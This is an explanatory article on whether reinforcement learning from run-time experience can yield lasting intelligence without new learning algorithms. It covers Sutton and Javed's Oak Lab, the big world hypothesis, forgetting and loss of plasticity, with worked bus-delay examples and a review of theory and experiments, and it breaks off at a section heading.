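# Can reinforcement learning from run-time experience produce lasting intelligence without new learning algorithms?

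## The claim, the opposing view and the ideas they rest on

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Richard Sutton, one of its founders, developed several of its basic methods, according to the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute's notice *John Carmack & Rich Sutton Partner to Accelerate AGI Development*. He shared the 2024 Turing Award, the main prize in computer science. On 13 July 2026 Sutton announced that he was leaving Keen Technologies, the AI company of the programmer John Carmack, to start Oak Lab with Khurram Javed, a former doctoral student of his who also left Keen.

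BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* quotes Sutton as writing that Oak Lab shares with Keen the belief "that intelligence is created and maintained from run-time experience". Run-time experience is what an agent (a system that acts) observes, does and receives as reward while people are using it. It contrasts with the data that developers prepare before release, during what Sutton calls design time. Sutton then gave the point of difference with Keen, writing that current deep-learning methods are "weak and inefficient, and need not more tweaks ...". The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* quotes him at greater length, adding that these methods need a thorough reworking before they can support the more ambitious goals of AI.

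The statement contains two claims, one about where intelligence comes from and one about whether today's tools can produce it. A person can accept that intelligence comes from experience and still think that deep learning, suitably adjusted, can produce it. Sutton has doubted this for some time. According to the blogger galtay's summary of his keynote at a 2025 conference, Sutton named inadequate learning algorithms as the biggest bottleneck on the way to superintelligent agents. All the components of OaK, the agent design he presented there, learn continually, according to the talk abstract in NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*.

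Oak Lab's stated "holy grail" is an agent with a trillion adjustable numbers that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses, according to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*. Javed concedes that this is impossible with current technology, because just keeping a trillion numbers in memory would probably use more than 20 watts. He said this in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, in which the venture firm's Sonya Huang and Alfred Lin put objections to both founders. The interview is the fullest account of the founders' reasoning, though the setting was friendly. Sequoia co-led the funding round that Javed announced in November (Cole, 2026, *Richard Sutton’s Oak Lab receives investment from Radical Ventures, Sequoia Capital*).

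### How a network learns

A neural network is a large formula full of adjustable numbers, its weights, which store whatever training has taught it. Deep learning means training networks that have many layers of these weights. The one-layer case, which *Learning to Forget* (2026) sets out line by line, shows the principle:

- prediction: y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …
- error: δ = y* − y, where y* is the correct answer
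- update: each weight wᵢ becomes wᵢ + α · δ · xᵢ

Suppose a tiny network predicts how many minutes late a bus will be. It has two inputs. The first, x₁, is 1 if it is raining and 0 otherwise, and the second, x₂, is 1 if it is rush hour and 0 otherwise. Both weights start at 0. On a rainy day at rush hour, the bus comes 10 minutes late. The prediction was 0, so the error is 10. With the step size α at 0.5, each weight rises by 5, and the network now predicts 10 minutes for a rainy rush hour. Both inputs were 1, so the update gives them equal credit for the delay, whether rain or traffic caused it.

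In a network with many layers, backpropagation computes how the error would change if each weight moved slightly. Gradient descent, the standard training rule, then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. The learning rate, or step size, sets how far the weights move. Developers normally pick it before training, and AIhub's *NeurIPS2022 outstanding paper gradient descent the ultimate optimizer* (2022) compares this to choosing an oven temperature before baking a cake.

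A step size that is too large or too small impairs learning. Lecture slides from the University of British Columbia (UBC, 2025) explain that with a fixed step size, progress is steady at first but becomes erratic once the noise in the data outweighs the signal. The textbook remedy is to shrink the step size as training goes on. This works well for training that has an end, but it is poorly suited to a learner that must keep up with a changing world, because learning stops as the step size approaches zero.

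Unlike the bus network, a reinforcement learner usually has no correct answer to compare itself with. Sutton's example is that a teacher can tell a pupil that the capital of France is Paris, but nobody can tell the pupil which muscles to move to say the word. The learner's only feedback is a reward, a number that measures how well things are going. The learner also has a policy, which is its way of choosing an action in each situation, and usually a value estimate, which is the total reward it expects from a situation onward.

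Suppose a delivery robot values its current street corner at 4. It moves one block, collects a reward of 1, and reaches a corner it values at 5. The old corner now seems to have been worth 1 + 5 = 6, which is 2 more than the estimate. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate rises to 4.2, and the policy shifts a little toward the move that turned out better than expected. This is temporal-difference learning. It uses the same error-times-step-size update as the bus network, except that the learner builds the target using its own estimate of the next corner's value. Most versions also count later rewards for slightly less. Importantly for the dispute, the robot's behaviour determines its data, so the data shift as the robot improves, even if the streets never change.

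### From training to a frozen model

*From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) describes how developers train a large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, in stages. In pre-training, the network learns to predict the next fragment of text across a huge sample of the web. It then trains on higher-quality text and worked examples of reasoning. The last stage is reinforcement learning on around a million practice environments, with the big runs occupying more than 10,000 processors for weeks. On balance, this stage now uses more computing power than pre-training. For one model, Beam, the developers pre-trained on 6,144 processors for under four weeks and then ran reinforcement learning on about 10,500 for four weeks.

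Reinforcement learning is therefore already central to these systems. Sutton and Javed object to the timing. When the training stages are complete, developers release a frozen model, meaning one whose weights no longer change. It can still do in-context learning, which means adapting to information in its current input, such as a user's earlier messages. Javed told Sequoia's hosts that any amount of training before release is fine and that the one big disagreement is over letting the model learn afterwards.

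### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

According to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has lost its way*, Sutton objects that with today's methods, new information overwrites old knowledge and networks lose the ability to keep learning. These are different failures, though people often confuse them, and the bus network can exhibit both.

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old abilities when a network trains on something new. After the rainy rush hour, both weights stood at 5. If the network then trains only on rainy middays, when the bus is on time, it first predicts a 5-minute delay. The error is −5, and repeated updates lower the rain weight to 0. The rush-hour weight stays at 5 because its input is 0 at midday. The network now predicts middays correctly, but for a rainy rush hour it predicts a delay of 5 minutes instead of 10. Weights of 0 for rain and 10 for rush hour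 would fit both cases, and training that alternated between them would have reached those weights. This is why developers shuffle their data, and why many reinforcement learners keep a replay buffer, a store of past experience that they train on repeatedly.

Loss of plasticity is the gradual loss of the ability to learn anything new. Suppose a network has a unit between its inputs and its output that adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the sum only if it is positive, which is a very common design. Suppose also that long training has pushed the unit's weights to −1 and −2. Since the inputs are only ever 0 or 1, the sum is never positive and the unit outputs 0 every day of the year. When the timetable changes and buses run 15 minutes late, the error is large, but a slight change to any weight still leaves the output at 0. Gradient descent therefore changes nothing, even after a thousand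 more days. A fresh network with small positive weights would learn the new delay quickly. Real networks have thousands of units and lose them a few at a time, and silent units are only one cause of plasticity loss.

Researchers test for forgetting by retesting the network on the old task. They test for loss of plasticity by training the old network and a new one on a task neither has seen, then comparing how fast they learn. The remedies also differ and can conflict. Very small steps would have protected the rush-hour lesson, but they make a network learn slowly and do nothing for the unit stuck at 0.

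### The argument in five steps

The new-algorithms view is the position that lasting intelligence needs learning rules fundamentally different from those of today's deep learning. Put in order, Sutton's and Javed's case for it runs like this:

1. The world outruns any training set. It is so much more complex than any agent in it that the agent's knowledge is always approximate (the big world hypothesis).
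2. An agent must therefore go on learning while it is in use.
3. When today's deep-learning methods learn continually, they forget, lose plasticity and waste data.
4. Adjusting those methods will not cure this.
5. Lasting intelligence therefore needs new learning algorithms.

Huang pressed hardest on whether the world contains more than a training set can cover, given that developers can now generate synthetic data without limit. Sutton called reliance on synthetic data a big mistake, since a small program can generate only a small world. Javed added that somebody has to decide which synthetic data are any good. To train a drone that flies by echolocation, as a bat does, a company would first have to find experts who already understood the problem. Huang countered that companies train many self-driving cars mainly in simulation and then adjust them for real roads. This is a good counterexample,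 and Javed partly conceded it. He asked how many engineers had built the simulator, and noted that they kept repairing it each time it diverged from reality. Their success shows that design-time training can work where a task justifies a large engineering team, but leaves open what happens with all the other tasks.

If the world is so much larger than an agent that it keeps surprising it, something in the agent has to change, but that could be a file of notes instead of the weights. Javed argues for changing the weights using the example of people who lose proprioception, the internal sense of where one's limbs are. At first they cannot walk, but over two or three years they learn to walk again by watching their feet. They relearn with vision a skill that had relied on proprioception for decades, and Javed doubts that a fixed network could do the equivalent with extra context. The example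 supports the need for deep change in some cases, but how often a software assistant meets such a case is an empirical question.

There is broad agreement on the basic failure of current methods. Javed said that if a developer updates a whole model on one new example, the update damages what the model knew before. The criticism that current methods waste data has two parts. First, a learner that depends on a replay buffer must store its past experience and process it many times, whereas Oak Lab wants streaming learning, in which the system learns from each piece of experience once, as it arrives. Second, ordinary gradient descent attributes part of each error to every weight, as the bus network did with rain, so it learns noise along with signal. Oak Lab's first research post was about this second problem, according to The Next Web.

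The argument depends most on the claim that adjustments will not help, which is also its least supported claim. It covers every adjustment anyone might try, so failed attempts can make it more likely but never settle it. Sutton did not argue for it at length in the interview. He called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" and proposed a two-part cure. The system would learn a separate step size for each weight, so that new examples move a few weights and leave most of them nearly still. The network would also keep generating new units at random and retaining the useful ones, since gradient descent only improves what is already there. These two parts match the two failures of the bus network rather well. But Sutton said only that the lab hopes to combine them in the next couple of years, and a promising cure is not evidence that other cures will fail.

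### The incremental view

On the incremental view, scaling and gradual changes to today's methods are enough. Its defenders can point out that deployed systems already adapt. Huang mentioned assistants that keep memories about their users and learn within a conversation, and suggested storing skills that everyone needs in the weights and personal details in the context. Developers can also retrain their models. Javed agreed that Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has updated the weights of its autocomplete model based on what its users do, and he counted this as continual learning.

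People who hold this view can accept that no training set covers everything in the world. They disagree with Sutton at one of two steps. Some reject step 2 as he means it. They agree that the system must take in new information, but think memory, longer context and a new version every few months can do that without any weight changing in use. Others accept that weights must change and accept the list of failures, but reject step 4. They expect larger networks, mixed batches of old and new data, careful step sizes and other modest repairs to reduce forgetting and loss of plasticity to a tolerable level. Good memory systems would support the first position even if gradient descent never improved, while the second depends on results about training itself.

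Javed objects that the Cursor approach pools data from thousands or millions of users into one update. This avoids damaging the model because the batch is large and varied. But a user who wants to teach the model something specific has only a single stream of experience, and must compete with 100,000 other people over what the shared model learns. The objection is fair for personal learning, but it doesn't apply when a company wants one good model for all its customers, as in much commercial use.

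Huang also asked why nobody is pursuing far more efficient learning if it is possible. Javed replied that the field is stuck in a local minimum, where any path to something better first leads through something worse, and that laboratories with products to sell cannot accept that temporary decline. This may well be true, but the same explanation could excuse poor results indefinitely, so it counts for little without a date by which results should improve.

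Lin objected that people gain most of their abilities by absorbing 10,000 years of accumulated culture, which is much faster than learning from experience alone. The two sides are closer on this point than the July statement suggests. Sutton said that prior knowledge and new learning should complement each other, and he expects future developers to copy an experienced agent and let the copy continue learning.

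### What keeps knowledge correct

In the July statement, intelligence is "maintained" as well as created by experience. The word "maintained" refers to a worry Sutton described to his interviewers, that any system that holds knowledge needs something to keep that knowledge correct. For a language model, people do this through a lot of corrective training, then check the result and freeze it. Once they stop, nothing corrects the model until its developers produce another version. Sutton describes a mind as changing all the time yet settling back into good order without drifting off "into crazy land", and knowledge that does this is self-maintaining.

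For this to work, the agent needs a way to find out that it is wrong, and it can do this by making predictions. If the robot's knowledge takes the form "this corner is worth 4" or "turning left here leads to the depot", the robot can test it by going there and use any error to correct it. Javed contrasted a simulator that people build, which improves only when people notice a fault, with a model of the world that the agent learns for itself, which can improve whenever a prediction fails. According to The Decoder, Sutton made the related point in June that generative AI imitates well but cannot evaluate its own output.

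Experience tests only what the agent happens to encounter, so knowledge about rare events may go unchecked for years while the weights that store it change for other reasons. The agent may then forget that knowledge with no teacher to notice. Freezing the weights also means that people get the same model that was tested, an advantage that a continually learning agent gives up. Sutton calls a mind that keeps itself coherent his company's biggest ambition, and nobody has built one yet.

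### A tweak or a new algorithm

Whether tweaks are enough depends on what counts as a tweak, which neither Sutton's post nor the interview defines. A workable definition is that a tweak changes a method's settings, data or size but not the rule that decides which weights change, by how much, and which units exist. A new algorithm changes that rule in a way that no choice of settings, data or size for the old method could reproduce. The old method here is backpropagation with gradient descent or one of its usual variants, such as Adam, which already rescales the step for each weight.

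By this standard, a smaller step size, a replay buffer, a longer context, a larger network and Cursor's periodic retraining are all tweaks. Sutton's IDBD, which *Learning to Forget* describes, is a new algorithm. It raises a weight's step size when the weight's recent changes agree with the correction for the current error, and lowers it when they disagree. IDBD dates from 1992, so "new" has to mean different from standard practice rather than recent.

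Javed gave a second, more practical distinguishing feature. A laboratory could not take an existing language model and begin updating it with Oak Lab's algorithms, because they learn how to learn alongside everything else and so must be used from the start of training. Adopting them would therefore be harder for a company than changing the model it already has.

Continual backpropagation, which Sutton and colleagues published in *Nature*, is a borderline case. Sutton described it in the interview as "exactly like backprop", except that the network keeps receiving new units with random weights. Ordinary backpropagation has that randomness only at the start and gradually loses it. No setting of the ordinary method adds new units during training, so continual backpropagation counts as a new algorithm under the distinction above, though an engineer who added it to an existing program in an afternoon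 might reasonably call it a tweak. If it works at scale, defenders of the incremental view could claim it as a gradual change, and Sutton could claim it as the new idea he had asked for. Its success would count against the view that size, data and settings are sufficient, but would fall well short of showing that deep learning needs a thorough reworking.

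## Theory: must an agent smaller than its world keep learning?

Since 2023, several groups have turned the first two steps of Sutton and Javed's argument, from the size of the world to the need to learn while in use, into definitions and theorems. The results support the second step, but in a weaker form than Sutton wants. They show that something inside a limited agent has to keep changing, but they don't require it to be the weights.

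### The big world hypothesis

Javed presented the big world hypothesis in March 2023 at a seminar of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), and he and Sutton set it out a year later in *The Big World Hypothesis and its Ramifications for Artificial Intelligence*. According to Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023), the hypothesis is that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, which could not represent the best policy even with infinite data. A larger training set would therefore not be enough, because the agent lacks the capacity to store everything it would need to learn.

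Sutton thinks it is obvious that the world is bigger than the agent, because the world contains many other agents. In the Sequoia Capital interview, he concluded that an agent needs an approximation tuned to the part of the world it is in, rather than to the whole world. When the agent moves to another part, the approximation has to change too. Researchers call this tracking, as opposed to converging on one fixed answer.

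*Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Marklund and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that predicts electricity prices in a market with two seasons, each with its own unchanging pattern. A large network learns both patterns and then has nothing left to learn. A small network with room for only one pattern does best by relearning each pattern when its season returns, so it never stops learning even though the market's rules never change. People do the same when they relearn every year how to fill in a tax form.

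Sutton had made a similar point in 2007. *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments*, which he wrote with Koop and Silver, showed that tracking can beat every converging algorithm even when a problem's rules stay the same. They demonstrated this first on a small invented problem and then with a program that learned to play Go.

Kumar and colleagues build a general objective on this idea: the agent should earn the highest average reward over an unlimited lifetime, given a cap on its computation at each step. Under this objective, forgetting something that never comes up again doesn't reduce the agent's reward, so it makes no sense to call it catastrophic. They also prove that a limited predictor's extra error is exactly the sum of two parts. The first, which corresponds to forgetting, comes from useful information the predictor held and then lost. The second, which corresponds to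 loss of plasticity, comes from useful information it met but never took in. In a complex enough world, an agent with no spare capacity can reduce one only by increasing the other.

The proof assumes an agent that makes perfect use of whatever it has stored, so it leaves out the faults of gradient descent. It therefore shows that even a perfect learning algorithm would have to forget, but not how far today's algorithms fall short of perfect, which is what Sutton and his critics disagree about.

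### An agent inside its own world

A defender of the incremental view can easily answer the electricity example by proposing a bigger network. A network with room for both patterns would not need continual learning. The same answer works against any theory that simply stipulates a limit on the agent.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) try to close this gap in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. They regard assumed limits on the agent as ad hoc and hard to reconcile with scaling, which has produced much of the field's progress. They instead derive the limit from the agent being part of its environment, which remains larger however much the agent grows.

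To make this precise, they treat the environment as a computation that can run any algorithm, and the agent as a finite region of it. One such environment is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on the cells next to it. Patterns in this grid can carry out any computation a computer can, so in principle some patch of cells could be an agent. A patch of any size has finite memory, so although a larger patch can produce more sequences of observations and actions, there are always some it can't produce.

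This establishes that every agent has a limit, but not that it gains by continuing to learn. For that, the agent needs a goal. The goal that Lewandowski and colleagues propose is a quantity they call interactivity. They measure the complexity of a stretch of behaviour by the length of the shortest program that would produce it, and then define:

interactivity = complexity of future behaviour − complexity of future behaviour given the past

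An agent that repeats one action forever scores about zero, because its future is simple with or without knowledge of the past. An agent that chooses its actions by coin toss also scores about zero, because its past doesn't help predict its future. To score highly, an agent must behave in complex ways that its past experience makes predictable.

The length of the shortest program cannot be computed in general, so the researchers use prediction error instead. The agent predicts its own future observations and actions, and its score is how much worse a frozen copy of the predictor does than one that keeps learning. They prove that an agent maximising this score is always limited by its capacity and always does worse if it stops learning.

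The second half of the theorem is close to true by definition, since a predictor that stops learning is identical to its frozen copy and scores zero. So the theorem shows that there is a goal for which learning never ends, whatever the agent's size, but not that delivering parcels or writing software is such a goal. Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the link between interactivity and the ability to adapt a thesis because of its "speculative and philosophical nature".

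They also ran an experiment in which the agent observed only its own actions. A deep network built from common units that pass on only positive sums, like the stuck unit in the bus network, failed to keep its score up. A deep linear network, which lacks that cut-off, kept its score up and scored much higher with more layers. This is modest evidence that a standard component of deep learning causes trouble when learning has no end. Linear networks aren't a remedy, because they can only compute weighted sums of their inputs, and most useful tasks need more than that.

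### A tracking example

How much does it cost to stop learning? A small example gives exact numbers. Suppose the typical delay on a bus route drifts. Each night it shifts by a random amount with variance 0.01, which is usually about a tenth of a minute. Each day's actual delay differs from the typical one by random noise with variance 1, usually about a minute. A learner keeps an estimate m of the typical delay, sees the day's delay y, and updates:

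m becomes m + a(y − m)

This is the update rule of the bus network with a single weight and a step size of a. Call the mean squared error of the estimate P. An update keeps a fraction (1 − a) of the old error and adds a times the day's noise, and then the night's drift adds its own variance. These contributions are independent, so their variances add up:

next P = (1 − a)²P + a² + 0.01

In the long run P stops changing. Setting next P equal to P and solving gives:

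P = (a² + 0.01) / (a(2 − a))

The a² in the numerator comes from fitting noise, and the 0.01 comes from the drift, which matters more when a is small because the learner catches up slowly.

| Learner | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Step size 0.01 | 0.51 |
| Step size 0.1 | 0.105 |
| Step size 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Copying the latest delay (step size 1) | 1.01 |
| Frozen after tracking with step size 0.1 | 0.105 at first, 1.105 after 100 days |

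The best step size is about 0.095, which is hardly better than 0.1. The frozen estimate gets worse by 0.01 every day. After 41 days it is worse than the learner with step size 0.01, and after 91 days it is worse than assuming that today's delay will equal yesterday's.

If the delays did not drift, the conclusion would reverse. A learner with step size 0.1 would never get its error below 0.053, while a plain average of all past delays would have an error of 1/n after n days and could safely stop updating once that error was small enough.

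In the same example, if a developer replaces the frozen estimate every 20 days with one as good as the tracker's, the error averages about 0.2, roughly double that of continual tracking. If the developer replaces it daily, the error matches the tracker's. The error added by freezing depends on how quickly the world drifts relative to the time between releases. If the world drifts slowly enough, the periodic retraining that defenders of the incremental view recommend adds almost no error.

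### When remembering beats adapting

Old observations steadily lose their value on the bus route, but in many real tasks they remain useful because old situations return or have something in common with new ones. In *To Retain or to Adapt?*, Lanzillota, Samiei and colleagues (2026) ask when retaining past experience helps. They compare two extreme learners that face a series of tasks and receive the same number of updates. The remembering learner trains on a mixture of everything it has seen, as if it had an unlimited replay buffer. The fresh learner resets its weights at the start of each task and trains only on current data. They compare the learners by average error over their whole lives, including the period when they are still learning each task.

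The remembering learner usually starts each task with a lead, but it may settle on a compromise between old and new tasks that is slightly wrong for the current one. The fresh learner starts badly and can end up with a better fit. If the compromise does carry a lasting cost, there is a critical task duration beyond which the fresh learner wins:

critical duration = (total start-up error of the fresh learner − total start-up error of the remembering learner) / lasting extra error per step of the remembering learner

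Suppose that with each new bus timetable, the fresh learner accumulates 50 units of error before it settles and the remembering learner only 10. Afterwards the remembering learner's error is 0.5 units a day higher, because it is still partly fitting old timetables. The critical duration is 40 / 0.5 = 80 days. The bus company should use the remembering learner if timetables change every month and the fresh learner if they change once a year.

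The formula assumes that both learners settle on every task and that all tasks are the same length. If remembering has no lasting drawback, the theory gives no critical duration at which remembering must start to hurt.

The experiments fit this pattern. On photographs of ten kinds of object taken between 2004 and 2014, which formed a gradually changing series, the remembering learner averaged 68% accuracy and the fresh learner 47%. Giving both learners four times as long on each task cut the gap by more than half but did not close it. On a series of five unrelated image collections, the fresh learner scored 47% and the remembering learner 43%. On ten robot-arm tasks, the fresh learner succeeded 51% of the time and the remembering learner 27%, though both figures had a wide spread.

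Other strategies lie between these extremes, and the best one depends on how the world changes. For a simplified class of problems, Lanzillota and colleagues prove that if the right answers stay within a bounded region, the learner should remember everything. If they move steadily in one direction, it should use only the current task. If they wander at random, as the bus delay does, it should remember a finite window. In one simulation, the best window was 173 tasks when each task lasted one step, 17 when it lasted ten steps, and one when it lasted a thousand.

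This result shows that keeping old data in the training mix, a popular gradual fix for forgetting, can make a system worse at its current job. But it doesn't yet show that a strong need to adapt requires new learning rules, because where adapting did better, the learner was an ordinary network trained in an ordinary way on recent data, with its weights wiped between tasks. The proofs cover simple loss functions, and the researchers say their experiments support the same account of deep networks without proving it. They left testing a learner that keeps its weights and continues training, which is closer to what Sutton has in mind, for future work. They also judge learners only on current performance, and say that remembering everything is still the right standard where memory matters more.

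### Learning after deployment

In *Position*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) apply this theory to deployed systems and argue that reinforcement learning should be continual under two conditions. The agent must be unable to reach the best policy with its capacity and resources, and it must keep receiving a trustworthy reward signal after release. A checkers program that plays perfectly does not meet the first condition, so it can stop learning. A household robot that seldom gets feedback may not meet the second.

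Where both conditions hold, they list four reasons the agent's situation will keep changing. The agent's own actions change it, as when a recommendation system alters its users' tastes. The world changes by itself, as when a robot's joints wear out. The people in charge change their goals. And the agent meets situations that did not come up in training.

Their main examples are Cursor's autocomplete model and the ride-hailing company Lyft. Cursor releases its model, collects data and updates the model in a cycle that takes 1.5 to 2 hours. In 2021 Lyft introduced a system for matching drivers to riders that updates its value estimates from live results, and it brought in over $30 million a year in extra revenue. Both examples show that learning after release can be useful, which supports the second step of Sutton's argument. But both use existing algorithms, so they count, at least for these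 tasks, against the claim that new ones are needed.

Systems that keep learning after deployment give up the advantage of running exactly what their developers tested, and Lyft's engineers wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult". Behdin and colleagues answer that a frozen system isn't safe either, since it gets worse as the world changes, and they recommend constant monitoring with a fixed policy in reserve. Their point about slow decay is fair, but it doesn't show that a system whose behaviour can change overnight is safer.

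### A frozen network can track too

All of this theory concerns whether an agent should keep adapting. Sutton's more specific complaint about language models is that their weights never change. The bus route example shows that adapting and changing weights are different things.

A network with one unit can implement the tracking rule with a step size of 0.1. Each day, the unit's output becomes 0.9 times its previous output, which it feeds back to itself, plus 0.1 times the new delay. Its error is therefore also 0.105 for as long as the buses run. The two weights, 0.9 and 0.1, never change. The estimate is stored in the unit's activation, which is the number it currently outputs.

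A frozen language model could do something similar with its context. Averaging the last 17 delays in its input gives an error of about 0.12, which is nearly as good. Averaging the last 200 equally gives an error of 0.68, so a longer context helps only if the model gives older entries less weight.

The formal definitions don't require an agent to store what it learns in its weights. Kumar and colleagues count everything an agent carries forward from its history as part of its "agent state", whether that is weights, a replay buffer or an external memory. Lewandowski and colleagues place their capacity limit on an agent's internal state. They suggest thinking of that state as a network's weights, but their proof of the limit assumes only that the state is finite.

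Behdin and colleagues use the definition of continual reinforcement learning from a 2023 paper by David Abel and others, in which a problem is continual if the best agents never stop learning. Behdin and colleagues point out that whether an agent has stopped depends on which policies one counts as different. If each policy is a fixed guess, such as "predict 4 minutes", the one-unit network keeps changing policy forever and is a continual learner. If each policy is a rule for updating guesses, the network settled on one rule long ago and has stopped learning. The network and its error are the same under both descriptions, so a proof that the best agent never stops learning doesn't by itself show that an engineer should update the weights.

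Behdin and colleagues accept that learning from context can in principle count as continual learning. But they consider it an open question whether a finite context is enough for an agent to explore and to work out which of its past actions earned a reward.

### What fixed weights may be unable to do

Defenders of the new-algorithms view have two replies, one about capacity and one about concepts. The first is that a context is finite. A set of weights is finite too. Kumar and colleagues point out that an external memory could grow without limit, but that searching it takes more computation as it grows, so a cap on computation limits its useful size. The same cap limits the number of weights an agent can update at each step. Whether memory or weights hold more useful knowledge for a given amount of computation is an engineering question, and the answer may differ from task to task.

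The argument about concepts is stronger. Sutton said in an interview that building a language model involves creating and organising new concepts, that this happens in the weights, and that it shouldn't happen only once. Javed argued similarly that extra context changes the model's state, but the model has already learned how to respond to each state.

Suppose the city in the bus example starts digging up roads everywhere, and the typical delay now drifts with a variance of 1 a day, a hundred times as much as before. The best step size for the new conditions is about 0.62, which gives an error of 1.6. The frozen one-unit network still has its weights of 0.9 and 0.1, so its error rises to 5.3. It continues to adapt to new delays, but at the rate that suited the old conditions.

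A larger frozen network could handle this if it had learned in training to notice fast drift and respond more quickly. But its training data would have had to include fast drift, or something similar enough for the network to generalise from. Even then, it could meet some other change that training had not prepared it for, and if the big world hypothesis is right, there will always be more such changes.

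Even so, this doesn't prove that a network with fixed weights can't form new concepts. A computer's processor stays the same while it trains a neural network in memory. Similarly, the agent in Lewandowski and colleagues' theory has an update rule that never changes, and everything it learns goes into its state. A frozen network with a large enough state could in principle run a learning algorithm in its activations, including one that forms concepts nobody gave it. So Sutton and Javed's claim that frozen models can't do this is about the networks that today's training produces, and only experiments can show whether it's true.

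If the weights do have to change, the theory gives even less guidance on which learning rule to use. Kumar and colleagues set aside the faults of particular algorithms, while Lanzillota and colleagues found that details of training matter a great deal. Changing only how a network's weights were set up and scaled, without changing what it could represent, markedly shifted the conditions under which remembering helped. This leaves as much room for gradual improvements to ordinary training as for an entirely new rule.

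To learn more, researchers need a test world in which larger agents keep doing better, but agents of every size do worse if they stop learning. Kumar, Jeon and colleagues (2024) called for one in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, and Lewandowski and colleagues offer their interactivity task as a candidate. A fair comparison in such a world would give the same amount of computation per step to a frozen network with a large memory and a network that updates its weights, then introduce kinds of change that neither had met in training.

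## Experiments: networks that lose the ability to learn

The theory suggests that a limited agent should keep learning, but it doesn't show whether today's networks can. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), a *Nature* paper that Sutton co-wrote, is the best-known evidence that they can't. The researchers trained ordinary networks on far longer sequences of tasks than usual, and many of the networks eventually learned no better than a single-layer network. They proposed continual backpropagation as a remedy and concluded that gradient descent is not enough by itself. Later studies have confirmed this decline in learning, but the conclusion about gradient descent is more doubtful, partly because of results in the same paper.

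### Long sequences of picture tasks

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. Dohare and colleagues paired up 1,000 kinds of object from it to make a long series of small tasks, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. For each pair, the network trained on 1,200 images, going through them 250 times, and then classified 200 images it had not seen. It kept its weights from one task to the next, except those of the output layer, which the researchers reset between tasks. The pairs don't get harder as the series goes on, so a fall in accuracy means that the network is learning less well.

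On early tasks, the networks classified up to 88% of the test images correctly. By the 2,000th task, their accuracy was close to that of a linear network, which has only one layer, and some did worse. The 2023 preprint of the study, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, reports a fall from 89% to 77%, where guessing would score 50%. Accuracy declined at every step size. Some step sizes worked well for a task or two and then failed badly, while with others accuracy rose for a while before falling.

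Three methods preserved the network's ability to learn over 5,000 tasks. Weight decay, also called L2 regularisation, shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each update. Shrink and perturb does the same and adds a little random noise to the weights. Continual backpropagation did best. Its final accuracy on each task was only slightly higher than that of a network restarted from scratch, but it got there much faster, needing ten passes through the images on the 5,000th task, compared with about 125 for the restarted network. Its earlier learning was evidently still useful, even though tasks rarely repeated.

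The next experiment used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs of 100 kinds of object. The researchers trained an 18-layer residual network, a common design in which some connections skip layers, on five kinds, then ten, and so on up to 100. They kept the old pictures in the training data, so forgetting could not explain a poor result. Because the task gets harder as kinds are added, they compared the network at every stage with an identical one trained from scratch on the same pictures.

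Up to 40 kinds, the previously trained network did better than the fresh one. After that it fell behind, and at 100 kinds its accuracy was 5% lower, which Dohare and colleagues compare to losing a notable advance such as batch normalisation (a way of keeping the numbers inside a network in a steady range). Shrink and perturb reduced the gap, and continual backpropagation closed it, reaching 76% accuracy. The network already used weight decay and batch normalisation, so these standard precautions were not enough on this problem.

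### An ant that forgets how to walk

The reinforcement learning experiment used a simulated ant-like robot with eight joints. It earned reward for moving forwards, with penalties for large actions and hard contacts. Every 2 million time steps, the friction between its feet and the floor changed to a random value between 0.02 and 2, and the robot had to learn to walk again. The robot learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that developers also use to train language models from human feedback. PPO did well until the first change, then did worse and worse.

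Part of the problem came from Adam, the variant of gradient descent that PPO uses. Adam divides a running average of recent gradients by a running estimate of their size. At the usual settings, the size estimate responds much more slowly than the average, so a sudden large gradient produces a very large step. Making both respond at the same rate helped a lot, but performance still declined over successive changes of friction. Adding weight decay or continual backpropagation largely prevented the decline.

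PPO also failed when the friction never changed. The ant improved for about 3 million steps and then got worse, and after 20 million steps it was failing in every episode. Experiments of this kind usually stop at 3 million steps, so researchers would not normally see the collapse. The ant's own behaviour kept changing its data, as the delivery robot's did. Dohare and colleagues attribute the collapse to the ant forgetting a good way of walking and then being unable to relearn it.

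Weight decay alone prevented the collapse only at a high setting, which kept the weights so small that the ant learned a mediocre gait. Combining continual backpropagation with a tenth as much weight decay worked better. Continual backpropagation alone was very sensitive to its settings.

### Three signs of decline

To study what went wrong, the researchers used a problem that needed less computation. They took 60,000 images of handwritten digits and shuffled the pixels in the same way for every image. The network saw each image once, then had to learn the images again with a new shuffle, up to 800 times. As its accuracy fell, three things changed inside the network.

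Some units died, like the stuck unit in the bus network. At one step size, up to a quarter of the units were dead after 800 tasks. With Adam, about 60% died early on.

The remaining units became more alike. Dohare and colleagues measured this with the effective rank of a layer, which is roughly the number of units it would need to produce the same output. Four units whose outputs always match each other have an effective rank of 1, while four equally active units that respond to unrelated things have an effective rank of 4. A network with a low effective rank starts each new task with few distinct features to build on.

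The weights also grew. A step of 0.01 changes a weight of 0.1 by 10% but a weight of 10 by only 0.1%, so a network with large weights may need many more updates to change its behaviour.

Larger networks declined more slowly, but in tests with layers of 100 to 10,000 units, even the largest lost some plasticity within 150 tasks.

### How continual backpropagation works

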